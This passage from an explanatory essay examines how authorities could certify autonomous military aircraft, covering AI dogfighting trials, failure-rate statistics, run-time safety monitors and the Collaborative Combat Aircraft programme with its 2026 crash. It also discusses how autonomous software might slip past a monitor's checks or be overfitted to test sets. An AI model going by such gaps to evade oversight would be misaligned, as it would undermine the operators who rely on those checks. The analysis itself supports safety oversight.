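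The rule never accepted a poor position, but at 10 miles it rejected almost half of the good ones. Each of these rejections could make the aircraft stop relying on its own assessment unnecessarily.

The equations have bigger problems than the allowance. In the second, the position gets better as either sensor's range measurement gets worse. This may be because the software gives less weight to a noisy sensor, or because of how Costello set up the runs. He writes that he kept the random errors constant at each point of the scenario to make the results repeatable. If so, the 729 runs are versions of one encounter with larger or smaller errors, and another sequence of random numbers might have produced different coefficients. The equations are also meaningless outside the tested range. With perfect sensors, the first predicts an error of minus 528 metres.

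To use the rule in flight, an aircraft would also have to determine how large its sensor errors were. That is feasible if the sensor's self-test detects the degradation, but a radar with a five-degree error may still pass its self-test.

The comparison with Cooper-Harper therefore only partly holds. Costello showed that a measurable quantity can be linked to a limit set by experts. But pilots give Cooper-Harper ratings after flying the task themselves, whereas the four officers judged one distance in one scenario. The study also covers only perception, the first part of situational awareness. The simulated aircraft didn't have to work out whether the approaching aircraft was hostile or what it might do next. Costello says both developmental and operational flight tests would have to confirm such findings before anyone could base a clearance on them.

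### Machine-learned agents in fighters

The US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) have tested software that learned to fight in simulation. They used the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Four teams supplied the programs, called agents. DARPA (2023) reported that the agents skipped the planned flights on smaller aircraft and went straight to the full-size jet, which saved a year or more.

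The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The last of them pitted the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human. The team practised defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose encounters in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Pentagon hadn't told DefenseScoop who won by the time of publication.

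Safety pilots on board could disengage the software through a mechanism that didn't depend on it. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to do so during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the safety pilots can't have been much protection when the jets were closest. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, the jets would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. The FAA's testers allow an airliner pilot about that long just to recognise an autopilot failure. The gradual build-up and the team's work training and testing the agents to respect the aircraft's limits and avoid collisions probably did more for safety.

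The test team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, about 5,000 per flight on average. This was a good way to develop an agent quickly, but because the software kept changing, an authority can't simply add up the 21 flights as tests of the same software. DARPA says that the demonstrations continued in 2024.

A European trial followed in 2025. The German company Helsing developed an agent called Centaur, and Saab put it in a Gripen E, a single-seat fighter. Helsing (2025) describes flights over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June in which Centaur controlled the Gripen and a safety pilot could take over at any time. The agent flew the manoeuvres for a long-range missile fight and signalled to the pilot when to fire. In the third flight, its opponent was a Gripen D with a human pilot. Saab (2025) says the team varied the starting distances, speeds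 and angles, and cut off the data from command and control to see how well the agent performed without it.

Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* describes a less ambitious test, in which the first two flights took place in a simulator and a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third. This would make Centaur an adviser. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*, agrees with the companies that the agent had control of the aircraft. The companies' account is more likely to be right because they were there, although they also have a product to sell. The confusion may have come from the firing cues, which the pilot did have to follow.

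| Trial | What the software controlled | Safety arrangements | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALOS on a UH-1, 2017–18 | Flight to the Marines, choice of site and landing | Qualified test pilot aboard, with stricter limits than the helicopter needed | Several, including two to avoid trees |
| X-62A, 2022–23 | Flight path in close combat | Safety pilots with an independent means of disengaging, and a gradual build-up | None during the dogfights |
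| Centaur on a Gripen E, 2025 | Manoeuvres in long-range combat | Safety pilot able to take control at any time | Not stated |

Saab says it could fly Centaur without an experimental aircraft and without keeping to military test ranges. That speeds up testing, but the agent doesn't replace the pilot. In The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), the head of Saab's Gripen business says the pilot is still the commander of the aircraft and will remain so. Saab planned more Centaur flights for the rest of 2025. Meanwhile, the US Air Force was converting more F-16s for larger autonomy trials under a project called VENOM. The results should inform its uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

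A safety pilot makes all these trials possible but also limits the evidence, because once the pilot takes over, nobody can observe what the software would have done next. It might have recovered by itself, as TALOS conceivably could have on 12 December. The cautious solution is to decide before the first flight that every takeover for safety counts as a failure, unless a reconstruction shows that the aircraft would have been safe without it. The results table for TALOS is full of passes, but by this rule it failed on at least two of 21 flights.

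### Three million hours without a failure

Even a perfect test record only puts an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures. If these failures happen at random and at a constant rate, the rule of thumb used earlier for check rides and pictures of wires also applies to flight hours. After $n$ hours with no failures, the rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ per hour, at 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to be shown | Hours without a failure | One aircraft flying day and night |
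|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would take a century to reach three million hours. A single failure in that time would raise the total needed to about 4.7 million. The software also has to stay the same throughout, and the test flights have to resemble later flights. TALOS made 80 landings with none aborted for safety, which by the same arithmetic is compatible with one unsafe landing in every 27.

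Flight tests are still worth their cost because many faults occur often. Six flights have a 91% chance of revealing a fault that appears on one flight in three, but 21 flights have only a 2% chance of revealing one that appears on one flight in 1,000.

A safety monitor can reduce the amount of flight testing needed. Suppose the decision software does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and an independent monitor misses one such event in 1,000. If their failures are independent, one dangerous event gets through per million hours. Engineers need about 3,000 flight hours to show the first rate and about 3,000 varied tests of the monitor to show the second, and they can run many of those tests on the ground. As with a pair of wire detectors, the team also has to measure how often the two fail together.

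### What simulation can add

A thousand computers, each running a simulation at the speed of real flight, would reach three million hours in 125 days. They could also put the helicopter in situations that no test pilot would accept, such as a wire appearing 30 metres ahead at night. However, these hours are weak evidence of safety if the simulation leaves out whatever causes real failures. Suppose an agent fails once in a million simulated hours, but the simulation leaves out a kind of dust that the aircraft meets once in 10,000 real hours and that always causes a crash. The true failure rate would be about 100 times the simulated one.

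Developers sometimes quote the experience an agent gained in training as though it were evidence of this kind. In The War Zone's report, Helsing's head of artificial intelligence says that Centaur flew the equivalent of about 50 pilot years in a few hours of real time. Even if that meant 50 years of continuous flight, it would be about 440,000 hours, a seventh of the hours needed to show a rate of one in a million. The agent was also still learning from its mistakes during those hours, so they are weak evidence of how often the finished version makes them.

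Before an authority relies on simulated hours, the team should validate the simulation against real flights, and the TALOS flights suggest what to check. The simulated helicopter has to move like the real one. TALOS planned an escape route that the helicopter couldn't follow accurately, and a simulator with the same mistaken performance figures would have shown the helicopter following it perfectly. The simulated sensors and computers have to be realistic too, including their delays. If the simulator had given the route planner a complete height map immediately, TALOS would have avoided the trees every time. Conditions also have to occur about as often in the simulation as they do in service. A simulator that contained only the cleared fields of Quantico would have predicted very few refusals in the desert.

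The best way to check a simulation model is to predict a flight's results beforehand, especially near the edges of the clearance envelope, and then compare them with the measured results. Matching past flights is easier because engineers can adjust the model until it fits. Developmental tests already supply suitable measurements, and engineers can test the model's predictions again each time the envelope expands.

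A simulation that passes such checks is most useful for conditions close to those the aircraft has already flown in. After the flight of 23 January, for example, engineers could have varied the height of the trees, the speed of the turn and the processing time over thousands of simulated take-offs. That would have shown how long the pause before departure had to be, and for which trees no pause would be long enough.

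## Issuing the clearance and keeping it valid

When the tests end, the authority won't have three million failure-free hours or a simulation it can trust over every kind of ground, but it still has to decide whether the aircraft may fly. Someone has to estimate the remaining risk, and a sufficiently senior official has to accept it, usually on condition that the aircraft stays within limits meant to prevent its mistakes from harming people.

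### Who may accept the risk

In the US services, the seniority of that official depends on the size of the risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers combine the severity of a possible mishap with its likelihood over the life of one aircraft:

| Likelihood over one aircraft's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
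| Probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: one in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Pentagon acquisition policy lets a programme manager accept Medium and Low risks. A Serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and a High risk to the service's top acquisition official. Getting aircraft into service is part of the job for all three, so they have some reason to accept the risks. The airworthiness authority can refuse the clearance, and the future users must agree to Serious and High risks, but people living under the flight path have no say.

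The matrix also rates each hazard separately. Suppose an aircraft has 20 independent hazards that could each kill someone, each with a likelihood just under 0.1%. Each is rated Serious, so the programme executive officer can accept it. Together they have a likelihood of about 2%, which would be rated High as a single hazard. An official should therefore ask for the combined likelihood before accepting any of the hazards.

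### Estimating harm on the ground

The simplest estimate of the danger to people below multiplies three numbers:

$$h = c \times A \times \rho,$$

where $c$ is the number of crashes per flight hour, $A$ is the area that a crash affects and $\rho$ is the number of people per square kilometre. Take an invented aircraft that crashes once in 10,000 hours and affects 0.005 km², a square about 70 metres across, in countryside with 10 people per km²:

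$$h = 10^{-4} \times 0.005 \times 10 = 5 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The aircraft would strike one person every 200,000 flight hours on average. Over a life of 5,000 hours, that is a 2.5% chance of striking someone. If everyone it strikes dies, the risk is High. Over desert with 0.1 people per km², the chance falls to 0.025% and the risk to Serious, so a limit on where the aircraft flies changes who may approve it. (The same aircraft has about a 39% chance of crashing at some point in its life. If it costs more than $10 million, the financial loss is a High risk by itself, even over empty sand.)

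The estimate leaves out shelter. Roofs protect people from a small drone, but much less from a ten-tonne helicopter full of fuel. The estimate also leaves out mid-air collisions, which could kill more people than crashes do on the ground. If the aircraft hit an airliner once in 10 million hours and killed all 100 people aboard, that would average $10^{-5}$ deaths per hour, twice the figure above.

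Average population densities can also mislead. Countryside that averages 10 people per km² may consist of empty fields and a few villages with 1,000 people per km². For an aircraft on a fixed route, engineers can add up the population under the route. An aircraft that picks its own route might fly over any of the villages, so engineers should assume the density of the most crowded area that the clearance allows it to enter.

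### Limits in place of evidence

The crash rate is the hardest number to know for a new aircraft. The rule of thumb used for flight tests is that $n$ hours without a crash support a claimed rate no lower than about $3/n$ per hour. An authority that wants to keep the risk on the ground at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour can make up for a short flight record by having the aircraft fly over less populated land.

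| Flight hours without a crash | Crash rate they support | Highest population density allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 per km² |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per km² |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 per km² |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 per km² |

A real authority would also count engineering analysis, so it might allow more than the table suggests. But the table shows why so many uncrewed aircraft make their first flights over deserts and the sea, usually under interim clearances.

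Other limits work the same way. Restricted airspace makes up for missing evidence about avoiding traffic, and a ban on flying in cloud makes up for a vision system that nobody has tested there. Required supervision can make up for weak evidence about the software's decisions, but only when the supervisor has time to correct them.

Each limit also has to hold after something breaks. An aircraft that stops responding to commands at 300 knots with an hour's fuel can reach a city 300 nautical miles outside the test range. In 2010 a software fault caused the Navy's Fire Scout to stray towards Washington. If the clearance relies on the aircraft staying over empty land, the aircraft needs an independent device that can end the flight before it leaves that land. Engineers then have to show that the device works when needed and doesn't bring down an aircraft that is working properly.

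A less obvious drawback of limits is that they keep the aircraft away from the conditions the authority knows least about. A thousand hours of flying over desert give very little evidence of how it will handle power lines and church towers, which is another reason to widen a clearance in stages.

### Euro Hawk and Protector

Germany's Euro Hawk shows what can happen when a programme leaves certification until late. It was a version of Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone, fitted with German equipment for intercepting radio and radar signals. Germany signed the development contract in January 2007, and the first aircraft reached Manching in Bavaria in July 2011. It made test flights under a provisional approval.

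In May 2013 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, cancelled the planned purchase of four more. Germany had already spent more than €500 million. His ministry estimated that approval to fly routinely in shared airspace would cost another €500 million to €600 million, with no guarantee of success. The aircraft had no automatic system for avoiding other traffic, and German certifiers lacked much of the documentation they needed on the American design. Northrop Grumman and its European partner, EADS, disputed the claim that certification costs were excessive. A parliamentary inquiry then examined how long the ministry had known about the problem.

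Euro Hawk followed planned routes under a remote crew's supervision, so its failure is not evidence against trusting software to make decisions. Germany couldn't certify even this conventional drone at a price it would pay, because it had bought the design before agreeing what evidence would come with it. It later planned to put the sensors on the Triton, a naval relative of the Global Hawk. It dropped that plan in 2020 and chose crewed business jets, which are easier to certify partly because they have the pilot that the rules assume.

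Britain's Protector had a better start because General Atomics designed the aircraft, the MQ-9B, to meet NATO's standard for large drones. Britain announced the purchase in 2015, and the first one arrived at RAF Waddington in September 2023. In 2025 the Military Aviation Authority issued a military type certificate, which approves the design. According to the manufacturer, the certificate allows flight without geographic restrictions, including over populated areas.

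A pilot on the ground remains in command of Protector, even though the aircraft can take off and land automatically. Protector is good evidence that an authority can certify a large uncrewed aircraft for flight over towns if the manufacturer plans for it. It isn't a precedent for an aircraft that chooses its own course, because the NATO standard excludes flight that the crew can't predict. If the RAF gave Protector software that rerouted the aircraft around a storm, much of the existing evidence about the airframe would still apply, but the certificate wouldn't establish that the new function was safe.

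### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), now entering production, will have considerably more autonomy than Protector. They are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from the fighters' pilots. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A prototype and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A prototype.

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* lists airworthiness among the prototypes' purposes, along with flight autonomy and mission system integration. The YFQ-44A followed on 31 October at Victorville, California, according to Air Data News.

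These first flights used flight autonomy, the software that takes off, follows a path and lands. Mission autonomy is more ambitious and works out how to carry out a pilot's broad instruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) reports Shield AI's claim that its version can reroute around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and finish a mission without human intervention. If the claim is right, this is a fully autonomous function, even though the Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous.

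In February 2026, mission software from Collins Aerospace controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. An operator on the ground sent commands and the aircraft carried them out, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). This was a useful test of the connection between the two kinds of software, but following commands accurately requires much less judgement than responding to the unexpected.

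Sources disagree slightly on when the other aircraft made its first mission-autonomy flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026), dated 12 February, describes both suppliers as already flying. Shield AI said a day later that its flights were still to come. Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026) resolves the conflict by quoting Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, on a flight of 24 February.

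### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company-owned airport in the California desert, destroying the aircraft but injuring nobody. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) announced a pause in flight tests the same day. Defense One (2026) reported that flights resumed on Wednesday 20 May, 44 days after the crash. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* once mistakenly calls the aircraft the YFQ-44A, which is Anduril's aircraft and kept flying throughout.

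General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the accident to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and unnamed "technical authorities" endorsed the change. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the autopilot was a new, high-performance design developed for this prototype.

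The centre of gravity is the point where the aircraft balances, and an autopilot needs to know roughly where it is to judge how strongly to move the controls. It shifts whenever the load changes. If an aircraft of mass $M$ releases a store of mass $m$ from a distance $d$ ahead of its centre of gravity, the balance point moves back by

$$\Delta = \frac{m\,d}{M-m}.$$

If a hypothetical 3,000 kg aircraft fires a 160 kg missile mounted one metre ahead of its centre of gravity, the centre of gravity moves back by nearly 6 cm. The autopilot therefore has to use the right figures for every combination of fuel and weapons, before and after each shot. Neither the company nor the Air Force has explained in its announcements which figures were wrong in April, or whether the error arose before take-off or in flight.

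The faulty autopilot was part of the flight software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* stresses that the flight software is separate from the mission software, which the magazine calls the "AI pilot". So the accident is no evidence either way about how well the machine makes decisions. It is a warning for anyone who plans to surround unpredictable software with conventional software and trust the conventional part, which can also be new, complicated and wrong.

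Helfrich said the response vindicated a policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, because it is much safer to find a fault through a crash over empty desert than through one beside a crewed fighter. However, the policy reduces operational risk only if the tests reveal the faults that would occur in service and the programme leaves time to fix them. Helfrich, an acquisition official, also said "we" had cleared the aircraft to fly again. It would be reassuring to know that the people who endorsed the repair didn't work for him.

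### Contracts and missiles

The Air Force awarded contracts on 17 June to produce both aircraft, as the FQ-42 and FQ-44. The awards came four weeks after the YFQ-42A resumed flying and four months ahead of schedule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000. A production contract doesn't clear an aircraft to fly. The announcement describes the winners as meeting mission requirements but doesn't mention an airworthiness approval.

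In July the U.S. Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the service's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the aircraft first carried an inert missile so engineers could check its handling. The team then tested the link between aircraft and weapon to make sure the aircraft carried out the operator's commands exactly.

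According to the same announcement, only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. A general quoted in it says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the human decides to fire and the software handles the steps that follow. Breaking Defense (2026) reports Anduril's account that its software received a target track and an operator then tasked the aircraft from beyond line of sight.

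An operator may approve the shot while the software picks the route, height and speed that put the aircraft in position. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers the decision to fire, and the flight clearance has to cover the software's decisions about the flight. The Air Force says the operator keeps command of the aircraft at all times, but in a war an enemy will try to jam the operator's link to the aircraft. The clearance must therefore rest on what the aircraft does when the operator can't command it.

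The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November, from an internal bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reports that the Air Force now wants at least 500 first-generation drones by 2032, and that testing has turned to practical problems such as how fighter pilots will control the drones from their cockpits. Ordinary airmen had already operated the YFQ-44A in an exercise in April. By August the service was testing portable control stations for field use, according to a list of U.S. Air Force releases.

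### What the Air Force has disclosed about the approval

Air Force rules require an airworthiness approval before an aircraft's first flight for the service, so an official presumably signed one for each prototype in 2025. The announcements only partly describe what that official approved.

| Question | What is public | What the announcements leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the flights? | The service's general rules, and an endorsement by "technical authorities" after the crash | The officials' names and the level of risk each accepted |
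| Which limits apply? | Tests have mostly taken place over the California desert | The limits on speed, weather, population and airspace |
| Why did the YFQ-42A crash? | The autopilot miscalculated weight and balance | Why earlier tests missed the error, and which tests the team repeated |
| What can the operator do? | Command the aircraft and decide on weapon release | Measured response times, and the aircraft's behaviour after losing its link |
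| How does the mission software fit in? | Its suppliers, and its separation from the flight software | Its level of rigour, and which of its commands the flight software can refuse |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew what the aircraft did after losing its link could jam the link and wait where the aircraft would go. But an enemy would probably gain little from knowing the rank of the official who accepted the risk, or whether an independent office reviewed the repair. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the Air Force has solved the problem of certifying a machine's judgement or has only kept the aircraft over empty land under close supervision. Those restrictions would be sensible for a test programme, but other authorities couldn't copy much from them.

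### Separating the software that flies from the software that decides

The Air Force owns a set of interface rules called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. Mission software that follows the rules should work on any aircraft that also follows them. The main purpose is to let the service change software suppliers without buying new aircraft. Separating the mission software from the aircraft could also make certification easier.

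Suppose the mission software can send the flight software only a few kinds of command, such as a new heading, height or speed. The flight software, acting as the safety monitor in a run-time assurance system, checks each command against the aircraft's limits, the terrain and the permitted area, and rejects any that would be dangerous. Engineers could then change the mission software without repeating the tests of engine control or stall protection, because the new version can't affect either.

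None of the Air Force's announcements describes A-GRA as a safety barrier of this kind. A shared interface guarantees only that both sides interpret a message the same way. "Turn left to 270 degrees" may be a valid command and still point the aircraft at the fighter it is escorting. To reject that command, the flight software would need its own data on the fighter's position, and the more data it has to handle, the more complex it becomes.

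The flight software can also depend on information from across the boundary without anyone noticing. If the mission software orders a missile launch, the flight software needs a message confirming whether the missile left, because that affects the aircraft's balance. A supplier could change the timing of that message by half a second, pass every test of the interface and still give the autopilot the wrong balance at a bad moment. The team should list every piece of information that the flight software takes from the other side of the boundary, and test what happens when each is late, missing or false.

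### Replacing one supplier's autonomy with another's

Anduril says that on 24 February the YFQ-44A switched in flight from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice and completed the same test points with each before landing. The flight is an impressive demonstration of the interface, but it doesn't show that the two programs are equally safe, because programs, like pilots, can fly the same exercises well and react quite differently to a bird strike.

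The switch between programs also needs evidence that it is safe. At 250 metres per second, a half-second gap between programs leaves the aircraft without new instructions for 125 metres. The incoming program may also lack data on a hazard that the outgoing one was avoiding. An authority could require the flight software to hold a safe course until the new program has verified its data on the surroundings, and could forbid switching near other aircraft.

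Switching mission software suppliers will be routine. Under the June contracts, six companies can compete to supply the software over six years. Three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) received production options for the first of two six-month competitions, and the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. Pairing those three companies' software with two aircraft types gives six combinations to clear, and including all six companies would give twelve, not counting different software versions.

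Six months is short compared with the time it takes to build up a record. If a fleet flew 2,000 hours in that period without a dangerous failure, that would only support a claim of at most about one such failure per 670 hours. The next version would start from zero unless engineers could show that the change didn't matter. In practice the clearance will have to rest on the parts that stay the same: the airframe, the flight software, any monitor and the limits on where the aircraft may go. The authority should still ask how often each new program makes the monitor intervene, because even a good monitor misses some dangerous commands.

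The payment terms also matter for airworthiness. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides useful combat capability, judged partly on operators' feedback. This is a good way to avoid paying for software nobody wants. However, it could also reward a supplier for software that continues a mission when turning back would be safer, unless the service counts safety interventions when it sets the fee.

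With several suppliers, part of the fleet can keep flying when one aircraft type stops, as the YFQ-44A did when the YFQ-42A stopped flying in April. But if both types later use the same primary mission software, one serious fault in it could ground them both. The Air Force could switch to another supplier's software only if someone had kept it up to date and cleared it on each aircraft beforehand.

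### Regression tests and retrained models

After any change, engineers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has broken anything. For ordinary software, they can trace which functions the change affects and test those. The April repair altered how the autopilot handled weight and balance, so a sensible set of tests would cover every combination of fuel and weapons, the take-off in which the aircraft crashed, and any other function that used the same figures, but could leave out unrelated functions such as the radio.

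A retrained neural network is harder to deal with because training can change every weight at once. Suppose the old version of a wire detector missed 200 wires in a set of 10,000 and the new one misses 100, but 60 of those 100 are wires that the old version detected, perhaps thin ones against snow. A squadron in Norway could then be worse off after the update even though the fleet as a whole is safer. The developer should report the new mistakes separately and check what they have in common. An authority might reasonably keep the old version flying in places where the new one is weaker.

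A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If each inadequate version has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Developers who can see the test pictures may also unintentionally adjust the training to suit those pictures. The authority can hold back a set that the developer never sees, and replace it after a few uses. Learning assurance already requires separate training and test data, but each update makes that separation harder to maintain.

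The clearance covers a configuration of the aircraft under stated conditions, so a move to a new theatre should prompt a review, just as new software would. An aircraft cleared in California may meet different radio interference, insects on the camera or a new kind of power line when its unit moves to the Pacific.

### Watching the fleet

Crashes are too rare to serve as the only warning. Safety interventions are more common, and operators can count them across the fleet. Suppose the evidence behind a clearance predicts that the monitor will take over twice per 1,000 flight hours. If it takes over seven times in the next 1,000 hours, the authority should suspect that something has changed, since at the predicted rate seven or more takeovers would occur in only about one in 220 such periods. Even if the monitor worked every time, the aircraft now relies on it more than the authority agreed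 to.

The clearance can state in advance what will happen if interventions reach a given rate. For example, five in 1,000 hours could trigger a review, and seven could return the fleet to its previous, narrower limits until engineers find the cause. A rule written beforehand is easier to enforce than a judgement made while a commander is waiting for the aircraft. But the rule also gives operators a reason to under-report interventions, so the aircraft should record them automatically.

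The count should also include operator takeovers, missions the software abandoned, and commands the flight software refused. The Navy already requires regular recertification of its carrier landing systems. This would suit decision software too, because its operating conditions change even when the program stays the same.

### Investigating when no pilot decided

After a crash with a pilot aboard, investigators usually have a fairly good idea of what a reasonable person would have seen and done. They have no such intuition about a neural network, and there is nobody to interview. But they can replay a frozen network's decision exactly, which they can never do with a pilot's. They can then change the inputs, for example by moving a tree five metres, removing the sun's glare or correcting a fuel reading, and see whether the decision changes.

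This works only if the aircraft stored the right data. A conventional flight recorder keeps speeds, heights and control positions. Investigators would also need the sensor data, the exact versions of the software and its weights, every command passed between the mission and flight software, and a record of what the monitor accepted or refused. Camera and radar data take up a lot of space, so the developer may need to store only the last few minutes in full. That would cover the final approach but might miss an earlier decision, such as one made half an hour before that left the aircraft short of fuel.

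Investigators can use those records to find out whether the sensors gave the software correct information and whether the software followed its specification. Cases in which everything worked as specified are more awkward. If a helicopter lands on loose plastic sheeting that no requirement mentioned, for example, the inquiry has to go back to the people who wrote and approved the requirements.

US military practice makes it harder to share lessons from crashes. The Air Force generally runs a safety investigation and keeps its findings and witness statements largely confidential so that people, including pilots who might otherwise hide a mistake, will speak freely. It may also hold a separate accident investigation that produces a public report. The case for confidentiality is weaker when software is flying, although its programmers and their employers still have careers and business interests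 to protect. The public explanation of the April crash is about one sentence long, so designers of other uncrewed aircraft have very little to check their own autopilots against.

### Who should answer for an accident

If the crash had happened over a village and the software had routed the aircraft there, five parties could plausibly have been responsible: the operator, the commander who sent it, the official who accepted the risk, the companies that built the aircraft, and the state.

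The operator is the easiest person to identify, and existing rules for uncrewed aircraft usually name one. An operator who ignored a clear warning, or ordered the aircraft over the village to save time, should be held responsible. But a fighter pilot directing several drones while flying their own jet may have had no real chance to notice a bad turn. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for a system they barely controlled.

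The case for holding a commander responsible is stronger, because he or she chose to use the aircraft on that day, in that place, and knew the alternatives. Commanders already answer for their subordinates, but they usually know those people, or know someone who does, and can remove one who seems unreliable. With software, the commander depends on a document written by other people. It seems fair to blame a commander only if he or she exceeded the limits in that document.

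The official who accepted the risk had the evidence in writing and the power to refuse. In my hypothetical village, that person may have moved to another post years earlier. That doesn't excuse the decision, though officials often escape blame this way. The best objection to blaming the official is that accepting a one in a million risk isn't a mistake just because the event then happens. If every accident ended a career, officials would refuse everything or avoid writing anything down. An inquiry should judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, and ask whether the official sought the evidence that was missing.

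Companies know their software best and are usually the only ones able to repair it, so making them pay for accidents gives them a strong reason to look for faults. US law limits this liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, the Supreme Court protected contractors from state-law design-defect claims if three conditions are met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The first condition is hard to apply to a learned function. If the specification was "avoid populated areas where possible", a court might decide that the government never approved anything precise enough to protect the supplier.

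Dividing the software among suppliers creates another dispute. The mission software's maker can argue that the flight software should have refused a command, and the aircraft's maker can reply that the command was valid. The Air Force owns the interface between the two systems, so it may be responsible for a fault that neither company could have found alone. To prevent this dispute, the contracts should state which side must detect each hazard.

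The state should compensate the villagers quickly, because they can't be expected to work out which module failed, and much of the evidence will be secret. The state also benefits militarily from flying the aircraft, so it is fair for it to pay. But compensation from public funds doesn't by itself give any individual a reason to be careful, so it can't replace the other inquiries. US service members are worse placed than the villagers, because a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *Feres v. United States*, generally bars them from suing the government for injuries connected with their service.

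The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when a sufficiently autonomous weapon does wrong, nobody can justly be blamed, because the programmer and the commander couldn't control what it did and the machine can't be punished. His argument is strongest for events that no one could have foreseen, but most of what goes wrong in a certified aircraft should be easier to foresee. The people who issue a clearance don't know which flight will go wrong, but they have estimated how often one will and agreed to let the aircraft fly. They can fairly be asked to justify both the estimate and the decision.

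An authority can make that easier by attaching a list of names to the clearance before the first flight. The list would record who wrote the requirements, who accepted each remaining risk, who must enforce each limit and who can ground the fleet. Anyone unwilling to sign for their part would have to explain why before the aircraft flew.
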